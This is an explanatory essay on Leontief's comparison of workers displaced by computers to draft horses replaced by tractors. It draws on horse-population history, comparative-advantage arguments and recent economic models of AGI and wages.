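# Leontief's horse analogy: could people lose their economic role as draft horses did?

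## What Leontief argued and how the comparison spread

Leontief's horse analogy compares people whose work computers can do with the farm horses that tractors replaced in the twentieth century. People use it to argue that a new machine can leave a whole class of workers with nothing to sell, even if every earlier machine made them better off. It is named after Wassily Leontief (1906–1999), a Russian-born American economist who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis. This method tracks how one industry's output becomes another's input, as The Harvard Crimson explained in *Wassily Leontief* (1973). Leontief had long been interested in machines and jobs. In *Why Economics Needs Input-Output Analysis* (1985), he recalled compiling his first input-output table to explain how technological change was affecting the American economy.

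A draft horse is a horse kept to pull ploughs, wagons or coaches. A factor of production is an input to making goods and services, such as labour, land or machines. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers as pay. The subsistence wage is the lowest pay a worker can live on, and its equivalent for a horse is the cost of upkeep. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Some writers also include physical work, which matters a good deal here because draft horses did physical work.

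### Muscle, mind and oats

Leontief made the comparison most fully in a 1983 address to the National Academy of Engineering, an American advisory body. The text is in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983).

Leontief started from the success of earlier machines. Over two hundred years, steam engines and their successors took over physical work, but people still had to control and guide them, which required more and more thought. The machines therefore raised the demand for labour, and competition pushed up real wages. Families took part of the gain as leisure. The American working week fell from over 70 hours a century before the address to 42 at the start of the Second World War, which Leontief described as voluntary technological unemployment.

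Computers break this pattern because they replace the mental work that earlier machines had made valuable. Leontief (1983) argued that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that machines would take on increasingly complex mental tasks. He therefore concluded that "man's role as the most important factor in the production process" would shrink, as the role of horses on farms had shrunk until tractors replaced them all.

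The usual reassurance was that a worker who loses a job in one industry will find one in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief answered that, as a general proposition, this is no more valid than the claim that horses displaced from transport and farming must have had some other productive use. The horses are a counterexample to the idea that displaced labor necessarily finds new work. They do not show that workers will in fact fail to find new jobs, and for that Leontief needed a further argument.

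Leontief compared workers' wages to the oats fed to horses. A farmer who cut his horses' rations could put off buying a tractor, because cheaper horses stay competitive for longer. Workers can likewise delay their replacement by accepting lower wages. But the delay is temporary, because tractors keep improving and rations can't fall below what a horse needs to live. Leontief thought the limits for human wages were narrow and "very sensitive indeed".

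To illustrate the argument, suppose a machine can do exactly what one worker does, at a cost that falls by 10 per cent a year, and that today the machine and the worker cost the same. A wage cut of 19 per cent would keep the worker as cheap as the machine for two years, and halving the wage would do so for less than seven. Once the machine costs less than the subsistence wage, no wage can both keep the worker alive and make hiring worthwhile. This conclusion follows if the machine matches the worker and its cost keeps falling. Leontief's claim that machines could improve "without any limits" was a forecast. He also compared the two at a given job and left aside other uses of the machine, an omission that later economists criticised.

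Leontief's address mostly avoids the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work, which is the standard charge against predictions like his. He granted that new jobs appear as old ones disappear, because richer consumers spend more of their income on services and firms buy services they once provided for themselves. But he argued that computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old smokestack industries, and that the shift into services had to slow once they made up 60, 70 or 90 per cent of output. After that, jobs would be lost faster than new ones appeared.

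Leontief was less careful in a newsletter piece from April 1983, where he called it "a simple fact that fewer people will be needed". The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the piece, and its author objects that American unemployment, above 10 per cent when Leontief was writing, fell to 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods. He also objects that Leontief said very little about new industries making products that people had not yet thought to want.

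Leontief also took no comfort from rising labour productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers (or hours). If a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators and a constant number of calls brings in automatic switchboards, the productivity of the remaining operators rises as others leave, and becomes infinite when the last one goes. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, had already made the same calculation for horses. If a constant harvest is divided by a falling number of horses, the horses seem to become more productive every year until farmers have no use for them.

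### The horses that could not vote

Leontief told the engineers that a market left to itself would tend to solve technological unemployment the way it had solved the problem of surplus horses. He joked that things would have gone very differently if horses had been able to vote and join the Republican or Democratic Party. The country could then have put its 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, and calling the scheme a matter of national defence might have been enough to get the money from Congress.

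Four years earlier, in 1979, Leontief had written that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Popular retellings tend to include the tractors but omit this difference, which changes the conclusion. Leontief used the horse to show what happens in an unassisted market to an input that is no longer needed, but what happened to people would also depend on politics.

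Leontief proposed sharing out the remaining work and separating part of people's income from it. Shorter hours, longer holidays, earlier retirement and more years at school would spread the jobs. He argued that raising hourly pay to make up for the lost hours would backfire, because more expensive labour gives employers more reason to buy machines. The missing income therefore had to come from transfers outside the labour market, like those Social Security and Medicare already provided. He wanted shorter hours because the long decline in the working week had stopped. According to the 1979 article, the manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Without further reductions, he expected technological unemployment to turn from voluntary to involuntary. He did not want to hold back the machines, and dismissed rules favouring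 labour-intensive methods as "Luddite medicine", after the English textile workers who wrecked knitting machines.

Leontief's best illustration of the income problem is in a September 1982 article in *Scientific American*, which the blog Conversable Economist also quotes at length. On a prosperous Iowa farm in the 1930s, the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week behind a team of horses. Fifty years later the farm was mechanised and the family worked much shorter hours. Their labour, priced at the going rate, perhaps earned less than before, but they lived much better because they owned the machines and collected the return on them. Leontief wanted transfers to do for factory and office workers what ownership had done for the farmer. The blog's author objects that the illustration leaves out the something like nine in ten of that family's neighbours who had left farming altogether. The objection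 is fair, though it rather strengthens the case for worrying about people who own no machines.

Leontief also made an exception that later versions of the analogy dropped. In his 1983 address, he said that creative imagination was the one human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace, and that art, science and leadership all depended on it. By his own account, it would provide few jobs, since only the imagination of a few outstanding people "acquires common currency", while everyone else would use theirs unpaid in private life.

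### From a congressional hearing to YouTube

It is uncertain when Leontief first compared workers to horses. He was doing so by 1979 at the latest, since *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* grew out of testimony he gave that year to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong by an economist who writes there as tim h, dates the comparison to 1966 in its opening passage. But the footnote to that passage cites the 1982 *Scientific American* article, so the earlier date lacks support.

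The economist Herbert Simon thought of the horse comparison before Leontief did. Joshua Gans reported in his Digitopoly post *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) that Simon, in the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), wondered what became of the horses and their jobs.

Most people who know the comparison today learned it from someone other than these two men. On 13 August 2014 CGP Grey, who makes explanatory videos under that pen name, released "Humans Need Not Apply", a fifteen-minute film on automation. Near the start, Grey imagines two horses talking in the early 1900s. HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply*, a collection of posts from a technology forum, includes a version of the exchange. One horse worries about the new engines. The other replies that technology has only ever made their lives easier. It says that horses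 no longer have to carry mail across the continent or charge into battle, and that there will be more comfortable city work for them as the cities grow. The second horse is wrong, and the horse population peaked in 1915. Grey adds that no economic law guarantees horses more and better jobs as technology improves, and that people find the idea of such a law sensible only when it is about humans.

Grey then argues that "mechanical minds" will push people out of the economy as "mechanical muscles" pushed out horses. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry About Our Jobs* quotes the narration as saying this would happen "not immediately, not everywhere", but to enough people to be a huge problem. In a passage that Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, singled out when the film appeared, Grey says horses became "unemployable" not because they grew lazy, but because hardly any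 work a horse can do now pays for "its housing and hay". He says many capable people will be in the same position.

Like Leontief, Grey moves from machines replacing muscle to machines replacing mind, but he drops two of Leontief's qualifications. He tells creative workers that they are "not that special". And where Leontief relied on the vote, Grey says that "workers always lose and economics always wins". He ends the film by asking what society should do about large numbers of unemployable people, and leaves the question open.

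Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, counted 1.5 million views of Grey's film within days, and by June 2026 the figure had passed 18 million. Grey has since changed the title more than once. By January 2026 its title on YouTube was "Humans Are Becoming Horses", after an example in its opening minutes. The analogy was circulating again by then among people who build AI, helped by a 2025 essay by Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic.

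Grey looked back on the film in 2024 in *Is AI Still Doom?*, an episode of the podcast Cortex. He said people at conferences kept telling him that they had first come across technological unemployment in the film. He thought his timing had been off, because he had expected driverless taxis to be common within ten years but found them only in Phoenix and San Francisco. He most regretted saying that such cars need only be better than human drivers, when the public wanted them to be perfect. Software had also progressed more slowly than he expected for a while, but over the last couple of years its progress had been "terrifyingly fast".

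Three days after the release, Digitopoly's *The ownership of the machines* (2014) questioned whether mass unemployment would follow, and reminded readers who felt sorry for the horses that there are fewer of them now. In the posts that HN Theater collected, one commenter calls the metaphor misleading because horses never had jobs. They were tools of the farmers and carters who did, and society grew richer as those tools improved. Others reply that an employer uses a worker in much the same way, and that being paid in oats makes no difference. The replies seem right about who gets hired, since the oats argument needs only a buyer comparing the cost of two inputs. The objection is stronger on what happens next, because a farmer could sell a surplus horse, while surplus workers remain, with needs and, as Leontief kept pointing out, votes.

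### Three outcomes under one phrase

"Going the way of the horse" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about the analogy often mean different ones.

The mildest version is that labour stops being the largest factor of production. This was Leontief's main claim in both 1982 and 1983, and he expected the labour share to fall. Pay can still rise even so. If the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent while total income quadruples, workers' combined pay doubles. Leontief went further in places. He thought involuntary unemployment likely unless the supply of labour shrank too, and the oats argument, taken to its conclusion, implies wages nobody could live on. But he did not predict the end of human work, and his exception for creative imagination is hard to reconcile with such a prediction.

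A second outcome is that wages fall below subsistence. A horse in this position can still plough, but its work earns less than its keep. This is the outcome tim h means in the LessWrong essay, concluding that if AGI arrives, no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment. Grey's "housing and hay" is the same test, although Grey applies it to large sections of the population rather than everyone.

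It is also possible that nobody would pay for human work at all. Horses did not lose all their work, since racing and pony rides still require, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it, "literally being a horse". But some people who argue from AGI do have this outcome in mind. One of the HN Theater commenters reasons that once machines surpass people in both dexterity and thought, no new jobs can appear, because a machine would be better qualified for those too. This outcome requires machines that can do physical as well as mental work, and customers who never care whether a person is involved. Brynjolfsson and McAfee rejected the assumption about customers in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, when they replied to Leontief in 2015.

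The LessWrong essay notes that median real wages in the United States have not fallen as Leontief feared, and that unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 high. These facts show that the second of these outcomes had not arrived, but they do not settle whether labour is losing its place as the largest factor of production, because labour's share of a growing total can shrink while wages hold steady and employment stays full.

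## What happened to horses, and what their case proves about past false alarms

Many economists answer Leontief by pointing to history. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier fears that machines would cause mass, lasting unemployment were wrong.
2. AI is another labour-saving technology like the earlier ones.
3. So the fear is probably wrong this time too.

The argument relies on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. This class runs from the textile machines of the early 1800s to the office computer. It includes Leontief's own forecast, because American unemployment fell after 1982 instead of continuing to climb.

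In the mid-1980s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an early reply to such fears, Mabry and Sharplin's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* The paper granted that nobody could fairly call Leontief a Luddite, then listed predictions that had failed. In 1961 Walter Buckingham said that about 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never make cars again, partly because of automation. The next four years brought 300,000 new jobs. In 1965 the business leader John Snyder said that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 American jobs a week. At that pace the country would have lost almost 40 million jobs over the next nineteen years (Mabry and Sharplin say 30.5 million, apparently a slip), but total employment grew strongly.

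Mabry and Sharplin also argued that such predictions fail because human wants are unlimited, so there is always more to produce, and because anyone willing to work at the going wage in a free market will eventually find a job. But unlimited wants don't determine who or what does the producing. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimated that the pulling power available on American farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960. Farmers wanted far more of what horses supplied, but they bought nearly all of it as tractors.

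### Horses had false alarms too

For most of their working history, horses also benefited from new technology. England began building canals on a large scale around 1750. A horse towing a boat can move about 50 times the weight it can pull in a cart, so some observers expected the country to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led to much more cargo, and according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, total demand for horses held steady or grew.

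Railways looked like a bigger threat. Before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven extra ones ran between the two cities, with room for 688 passengers a day, according to the Annual Register's *The benefits of railways* (1832). An inside seat cost ten shillings by coach and five by rail, and the trains carried 700,000 people in their first eighteen months. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831, and he was right about this route, where only one of the 29 coaches was left by 1833.

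But people and goods still had to get from the station to the door, and that took horses. *Horse drawn society* (2008) quotes the historian F. M. L. Thompson, who wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". Railway companies bid up the price of horses. In 1872 the London and South Western paid £54 17s for the type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, a rise of 23 per cent. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web. *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008) dates the peak of British horse transport to the early years of the twentieth century, long after the railways had spread across the country.

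Steam power failed to replace horses on American farms. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes steam traction engines that weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and were always in danger of exploding. Manufacturers built only about 4,000 a year in the decade after 1900, and animal power on farms was growing much faster than steam power.

### How quickly the horses went

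The table shows census counts from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules* alongside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | – |
| 1880 | 12.2 | – |
| 1910 | 24.1 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
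| 1959 | 3.0 | 97% (1960) |

Published figures for the peak disagree because they count different animals. A yearbook entry reposted as *1938* (2013) gives 21.4 million in 1915, the year in CGP Grey's film, but it leaves out mules and any horses not on farms. The number of mules was still rising then, so horses and mules together peaked later, at 26.7 million in 1918 by Olmstead and Rhode's count. Including animals in towns and mines raises the totals for earlier years, which is how The Victorian Web arrives at 27.5 million for 1910. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) puts the number of horses off farms at nearly 3.2 million in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920.

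Andy Jones's 2025 essay "Horses" has a more serious discrepancy. Jones writes that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the census shows a fall of 60 per cent for horses and mules on farms. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* shows the same fall for horses alone, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million. A fall of nearly 90 per cent took the four decades after 1920. Horses in towns did disappear as fast as Jones describes, but earlier. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

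Jones's main point still holds after the correction. He argues that engines improved steadily, by about 20 per cent a decade for 200 years, and that horses kept their place for the first 120 of those years. They then lost it suddenly, because buyers switch from horse to engine once the engine passes the point where the two are equal. Suppose an engine starts out one twentieth as useful as a horse at the same price and improves at Jones's rate. After 120 years it is still less than half as useful. After 160 years it is 92 per cent as useful, so a sensible buyer still chooses the horse, but ten years later it is 111 per cent as useful and the buyer chooses the engine. *Step changes from steady progress*, commenting on Jones, explains that decades of improvement can look like no change to anyone who watches only which option buyers choose.

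The crossing was less abrupt on farms, because farmers faced many such choices rather than one. A tractor might be worth buying for ploughing a large farm but not for planting a small one. The decline still sped up. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported that numbers fell by 44 per cent in the twenty years to 1940, by 46 per cent in the next ten, and by 57 per cent in the eight after that. Those are annual declines of roughly 3, 6 and 10 per cent.

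Engine power doesn't explain the timing very well either. Early petrol tractors could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could do this work, and it could also power the machines it towed. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors take over hauling. General-purpose models made up 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940. The tractor had become what *Learning (more) from horse employment history* calls a general substitute, a technology that can replace a worker or animal in nearly all its uses.

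Little of this was visible on farms in 1940. According to the census survey that Olmstead and Rhode reproduce, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and under 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. (The remaining 24 per cent had neither, and many of them probably hired contractors.) Yet tractors already supplied about 65 per cent of the pulling power. By 1954 the share of farms with animals and no tractor had fallen to 17 per cent.

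In 1915 a tractor company promised in a sales booklet that farmers would always have to keep some horses for "the light jobs". It was right that some work would remain, but there was far too little to keep 25 million horses busy. Csorba found that in 1956 about a third of farms still worked a horse or mule at least one day a year, mostly with light implements such as planters and cultivators. Two-thirds of those farms used their animals for fewer than ten days.

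### What a forecaster in 1900 would have got wrong

By 1900, the number of horses on American farms had risen at every census since 1840, even as railways spread and steam power arrived on the farm. A forecaster relying on that record would have predicted further growth, and the forecast would have held for fifteen or twenty years before failing completely. The optimists' first premise was true of horses in 1900, but the conclusion was false. A good record therefore can't rule out that the next machine will be a general substitute.

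The case of horses doesn't show that the next alarm about a machine will probably be true. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb from probability theory, the chance that the next alarm is true after ten false alarms and no true one is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. Counting horses as a single true alarm raises it to 2 in 13, or about 15 per cent. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the rule assumes that all the cases are alike, and whether AI is like the power loom is what's in dispute.

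Sorting the cases by what the machine could do is more useful. Canals, railways and steam ploughs replaced horses in some tasks and often made their remaining tasks more valuable. The earlier machines that optimists cite did the same to people. Such cases are good evidence about the next partial substitute, but poor evidence about a general one. The optimists' argument therefore depends mostly on their second premise, that AI is like earlier technologies, which history alone can't establish.

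Joshua Gans, writing on Digitopoly, objected that horses, unlike workers, were capital. When engines replaced them, owners swapped one kind of equipment for another, and the people who lost out were those who had invested in horses. Because breeders decide how many horses there are, a falling horse population is a sign of falling demand. If demand for workers fell, the population would stay the same, and the harm would show up in pay and unemployment.

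The objection is weaker evidence that workers are safe. Gans himself applies the test in Leontief's oats argument to both horses and workers. Having owners did not help horses find new work either. Farmers with spare horses had good reason to look for other uses for them, but no new use turned up to save the trade. The average value of a farm horse fell from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 at the start of 1939, according to *1938*.

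A stronger reason for optimism is that people can learn new tasks, as the spread of the tractor shows. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving American farms the labour of at least 1.7 million workers, equal to about a quarter of everyone then employed in farming. White calculates that the country would have been almost 10 per cent poorer in 1955 without the tractor. Many people who left the land moved to the growing cities and took jobs in factories and services. The tractor displaced horses too, but they could do little besides pull, whereas a farmhand could drive the tractor, weld or keep accounts.

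### Is AI becoming a general substitute?

Farmhands were protected because they could do many things that a tractor couldn't. In mental work, AI is already reducing the number of things that only people can do. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, describes GDPval, an OpenAI test whose tasks come from 44 occupations and take professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as at least as good as a professional's 83 per cent of the time.

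AI did far worse on longer jobs. The Remote Labor Index, a test by Scale AI, uses freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026 the best system completed about 4 per cent of them to a professional standard. Tawil cites sceptics who blame weak planning and reasoning. Developers have since released stronger systems, so this low score is more likely to be out of date than the other result.

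Unreliability is another obstacle, because an employer may have to check all of an AI system's work even if 99 per cent of it is right. Early tractors were unreliable too. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early buyer, recalled that before better air filters were available, his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Better filters and other modest improvements solved much of that problem. AI's errors may be harder to fix, and Tawil notes that some computer scientists think made-up answers are impossible to eliminate.

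Physical work is a bigger gap. Tawil lists the difficulty of putting AI into robots among the barriers to full automation, and expects construction and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future. AI that can do all mental work but can't lay bricks would be a general substitute for office workers but only a partial one for workers as a whole. It would resemble the tractors of 1917, which ploughed very well but were useless for working between crop rows. The comparison isn't very comforting, because general-purpose tractors arrived seven years later.

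Leontief's exemption for creative imagination looks weaker than it did in 1983. In a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble, which Tawil also describes, individual employees with AI matched teams without it at solving real product innovation problems. The best human imagination may keep its value, but Leontief expected it to provide few jobs.

Employment figures do not yet show a decline like that of the horses. Brookings, the Washington research institute, reviewed the American studies in 2026 and called the evidence inconclusive. One study of payroll records found that employment fell more for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Tawil gives the relative decline as 16 per cent for those aged 22 to 25. A study using a government survey found that unemployment had risen less among the more exposed workers. Another found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began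 to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and suggested higher interest rates as the cause. The mix of occupations has been changing about as fast as it did after commercial computers and the internet arrived.

These findings suggest that mass displacement has not happened so far. They are much weaker evidence about what comes next, as Brookings warns, partly because fewer than a fifth of American firms were using AI. The number of horses was an equally poor guide to the future in 1915, when it was at its peak and the machine that would replace them was already on sale. A forecaster would have learned more by asking which farm tasks still needed a horse and how quickly that list was shrinking.

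In January 2026, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, two analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, took up the horse question in a paper titled "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?" According to Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, they answered that we should be quite concerned, but not too concerned. They estimate that AI could automate 25 per cent of working hours in the United States. Their baseline is a 15 per cent rise in labour productivity, and they infer from the past relationship between such gains and job losses that 6 to 7 per cent of jobs will be lost while firms adopt AI. They expect this to add about 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate at its peak, or roughly a million people.

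If a million people are 0.6 per cent of the workforce, then 6 to 7 per cent of jobs is about ten million. The forecast therefore depends on about nine in ten of those workers having found new work, or not yet having lost their jobs, when unemployment peaks. To support this, Briggs and Dong point out that only 40 per cent of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, and that more than six million have computer-related jobs that did not exist 30 or 40 years ago.

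That is good evidence of how people adjust when a machine takes over part of their work. But Briggs and Dong assume from the start that the substitution is partial, with people keeping three-quarters of working hours, and they take the rate of job loss from earlier technologies that were also partial substitutes. An analyst applying the same method to horses in 1910, using canals and railways as precedents, would have forecast that horses would lose some coach routes and gain plenty of new work in towns.

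## Why comparative advantage did not save the horse, and whether it would save workers

Briggs and Dong expect people to keep most of today's work. Some economists make the stronger claim that people would keep useful work even if machines became better than them at everything. They rely on comparative advantage. The producer who gives up the least other output to do a task has a comparative advantage in it. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary, but each hour she types is an hour she can't operate, so the secretary does the typing.

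The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth applied comparative advantage to automation in a 2015 paper. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a passage in which they call it "nonsensical" to suggest that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities. They conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks.

Unless a machine outdoes a person by exactly the same factor at everything, the person has a comparative advantage in the task where they are least far behind. The same is true of horses. Greenspun (2008), in *Will smarter computers replace humans?*, quotes the historian Gregory Clark, who reports that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but that it was "so low that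 it did not pay for their feed".

### One horse, one tractor and three acres

The LessWrong essay gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is better at both. But for each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. The farmer in the example has one horse and one tractor, has three acres to plough every day, and can sell any spare hauling.

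| Arrangement | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor does everything | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Horse ploughs one acre, tractor does the rest | 3 | 30 |

The horse is most useful at the plough, where it frees the tractor to haul 10 extra ton-miles a day, twice what the horse could haul itself. At an illustrative 10 cents per ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1.00 a day. If its upkeep costs $1.20, the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, which makes that its best job but doesn't guarantee that the work covers its upkeep.

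The tractor also helps set the price of hauling. If anyone can hire another tractor for $5 a day, competition pushes that price towards 10 cents a ton-mile. No farmer will then pay more than $1.00 for a horse that saves a fifth of a tractor's day. If the hire price falls to $4, the most the horse can earn falls to 80 cents.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for people. He assumes an AGI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, a person's wage converges to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, meaning the value of what it could have produced elsewhere. This could be a good wage if computing power stays scarce and very productive.

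Tractors did not stay scarce. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the number of American firms making them rose from 6 in 1905 to 186 in 1921. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his best-selling model from $625 to $395.

### Why cheaper feed was not enough

A machine that lowers the value of a worker's labour may also lower the cost of living. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, which discusses Mokyr and his colleagues and the idea of "peak horse", says the remaining hope is that machines will cut the price of goods faster than they cut the value of the median worker's labour.

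Horses did get some of this benefit. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so each horse that a tractor replaced left more feed for the others. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. In the example, suppose feed makes up 60 cents of the $1.20. Halving its price lowers upkeep to 90 cents, so the horse is worth keeping again until the price of hauling falls below 9 cents a ton-mile. Even if feed were free, the other 60 cents of upkeep would remain, and the horse would not be worth keeping once the price of hauling fell below 6 cents.

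Those other costs included shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 760 million hours a year in animal care, on top of 940 million hours in the fields. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* reports that real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made horses more expensive to use because working with them took so much labour. With wages held at their 1910 level, Manuelli and Seshadri's model of American farming in that paper predicts about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s.

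The two papers disagree about whether cheaper horses slowed the adoption of tractors. After inflation, the price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode think this delayed the tractor, especially in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri find that it hardly mattered, because buying the horse was a small part of the cost of using one. Either way, cheaper horses and hay only delayed the change, as in Leontief's oats argument.

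The parallel with people is imperfect because AGI could cut living costs more broadly than tractors cut the cost of keeping a horse, as the LessWrong essay's author concedes in the comments. Cheap AI might lower the price of housing and medical care as well as food. People could then live on lower wages, but wages could still fall faster than living costs.

### Tabarrok's case that people are different

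Maxwell Tabarrok had argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless. His reply to the horse analogy, *What About The Horses?* (2025), argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses. A perfect substitute replaces another input at the same rate in every task. An AI system that can do the work of ten software engineers is a perfect substitute for people only if it can also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. If a system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is better used for programming, which leaves work in economics for people. Adding more such systems then increases how much an extra person can add to output.

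Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok puts it at just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and thinks AI differs from people more than people differ from each other. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate 5.46 for tractors and horses. If the cost of tractor power halves relative to that of horse power, farmers use four times as much tractor power per unit of horse power at an elasticity of 2, and about 44 times as much at 5.46.

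The estimate supports Tabarrok's view that horses faced an unusually close substitute. It also shows that a substitute can take nearly all the work without being perfect. In the farm example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, which makes it an imperfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition. That imperfection raises the horse's worth from 50 cents to $1.00 a day, but the farmer still sells the horse. As critics of the essay pointed out, a buyer will choose the engine for every job if it is cheaper for each one, even if its advantage varies between jobs.

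Tabarrok accepts that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall even faster. His case therefore leans heavily on a second difference, that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment. Farmers still make a living although food has become much cheaper, because a tractor lets each of them grow far more of it. Tabarrok expects people to move up in the same way, for instance by running research labs or companies staffed by AI. He also points out that wages rose over the long run while the number of workers grew enormously, even though workers are much closer substitutes for one another than AI is for them. Technology and capital grew faster than the workforce. (His third argument, about what the owners of AI will buy, concerns demand for human services.)

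This fits what happened to farmhands, but it is less convincing for an AGI that can also control robots, which could drive the tractor too. A skill can also become less useful when its surroundings change. A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that a horse is less practical in a city rebuilt for cars, and that a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues may get less done once 99 per cent of them are AI systems.

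### Machines that can be copied

In the example of one horse and one tractor, the tractor's time is scarce. A farmer who can cheaply buy a second tractor has much less reason to keep a horse to free up the first. Tabarrok's critics make the same objection about AI. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, while copying a trained AI system takes minutes, provided there is hardware to run it on.

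The supply of horses fell in response to lower prices. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of rearing one reduced the proportion of colts in the herd by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. Fewer colts meant less competition for the remaining horses. Workers would get little relief of this kind because, as Gans pointed out, their numbers don't follow demand for their labour.

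Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds an argument on this difference in supply. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any new tasks that appear. His starting point is a standard formula for output:

Output = A L^a K^b

L is labour, K is capital (machines and buildings), and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are fractions that measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which here is a A L^(a−1) K^b. Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows.

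If a is two-thirds and b is one-third, an eightfold increase in labour halves the wage. AGIs that fully replace people count as labour in this formula, so building enough of them would halve the wage too. An eightfold increase in capital would restore the wage, but Barnett thinks capital may lag at first. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

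Barnett doesn't think this settles the matter, because AGI could also speed up construction and invention. He finds it plausible that wages will rise for many years, but he is pessimistic about the long run because investment can't expand land and energy indefinitely. Suppose land has a small role in the formula, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.3. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage halves. Better technology can offset this only while it keeps improving, and Barnett argues that physical limits must eventually stop it. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

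In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because hunger shrinks the workforce until wages recover. With AGI, the lower limit becomes the cost of running the machines, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. A growing number of machines could even make food more expensive by bidding up the price of land. Barnett says comparative advantage doesn't rule any of this out, since a person can have work to do however low the wage.

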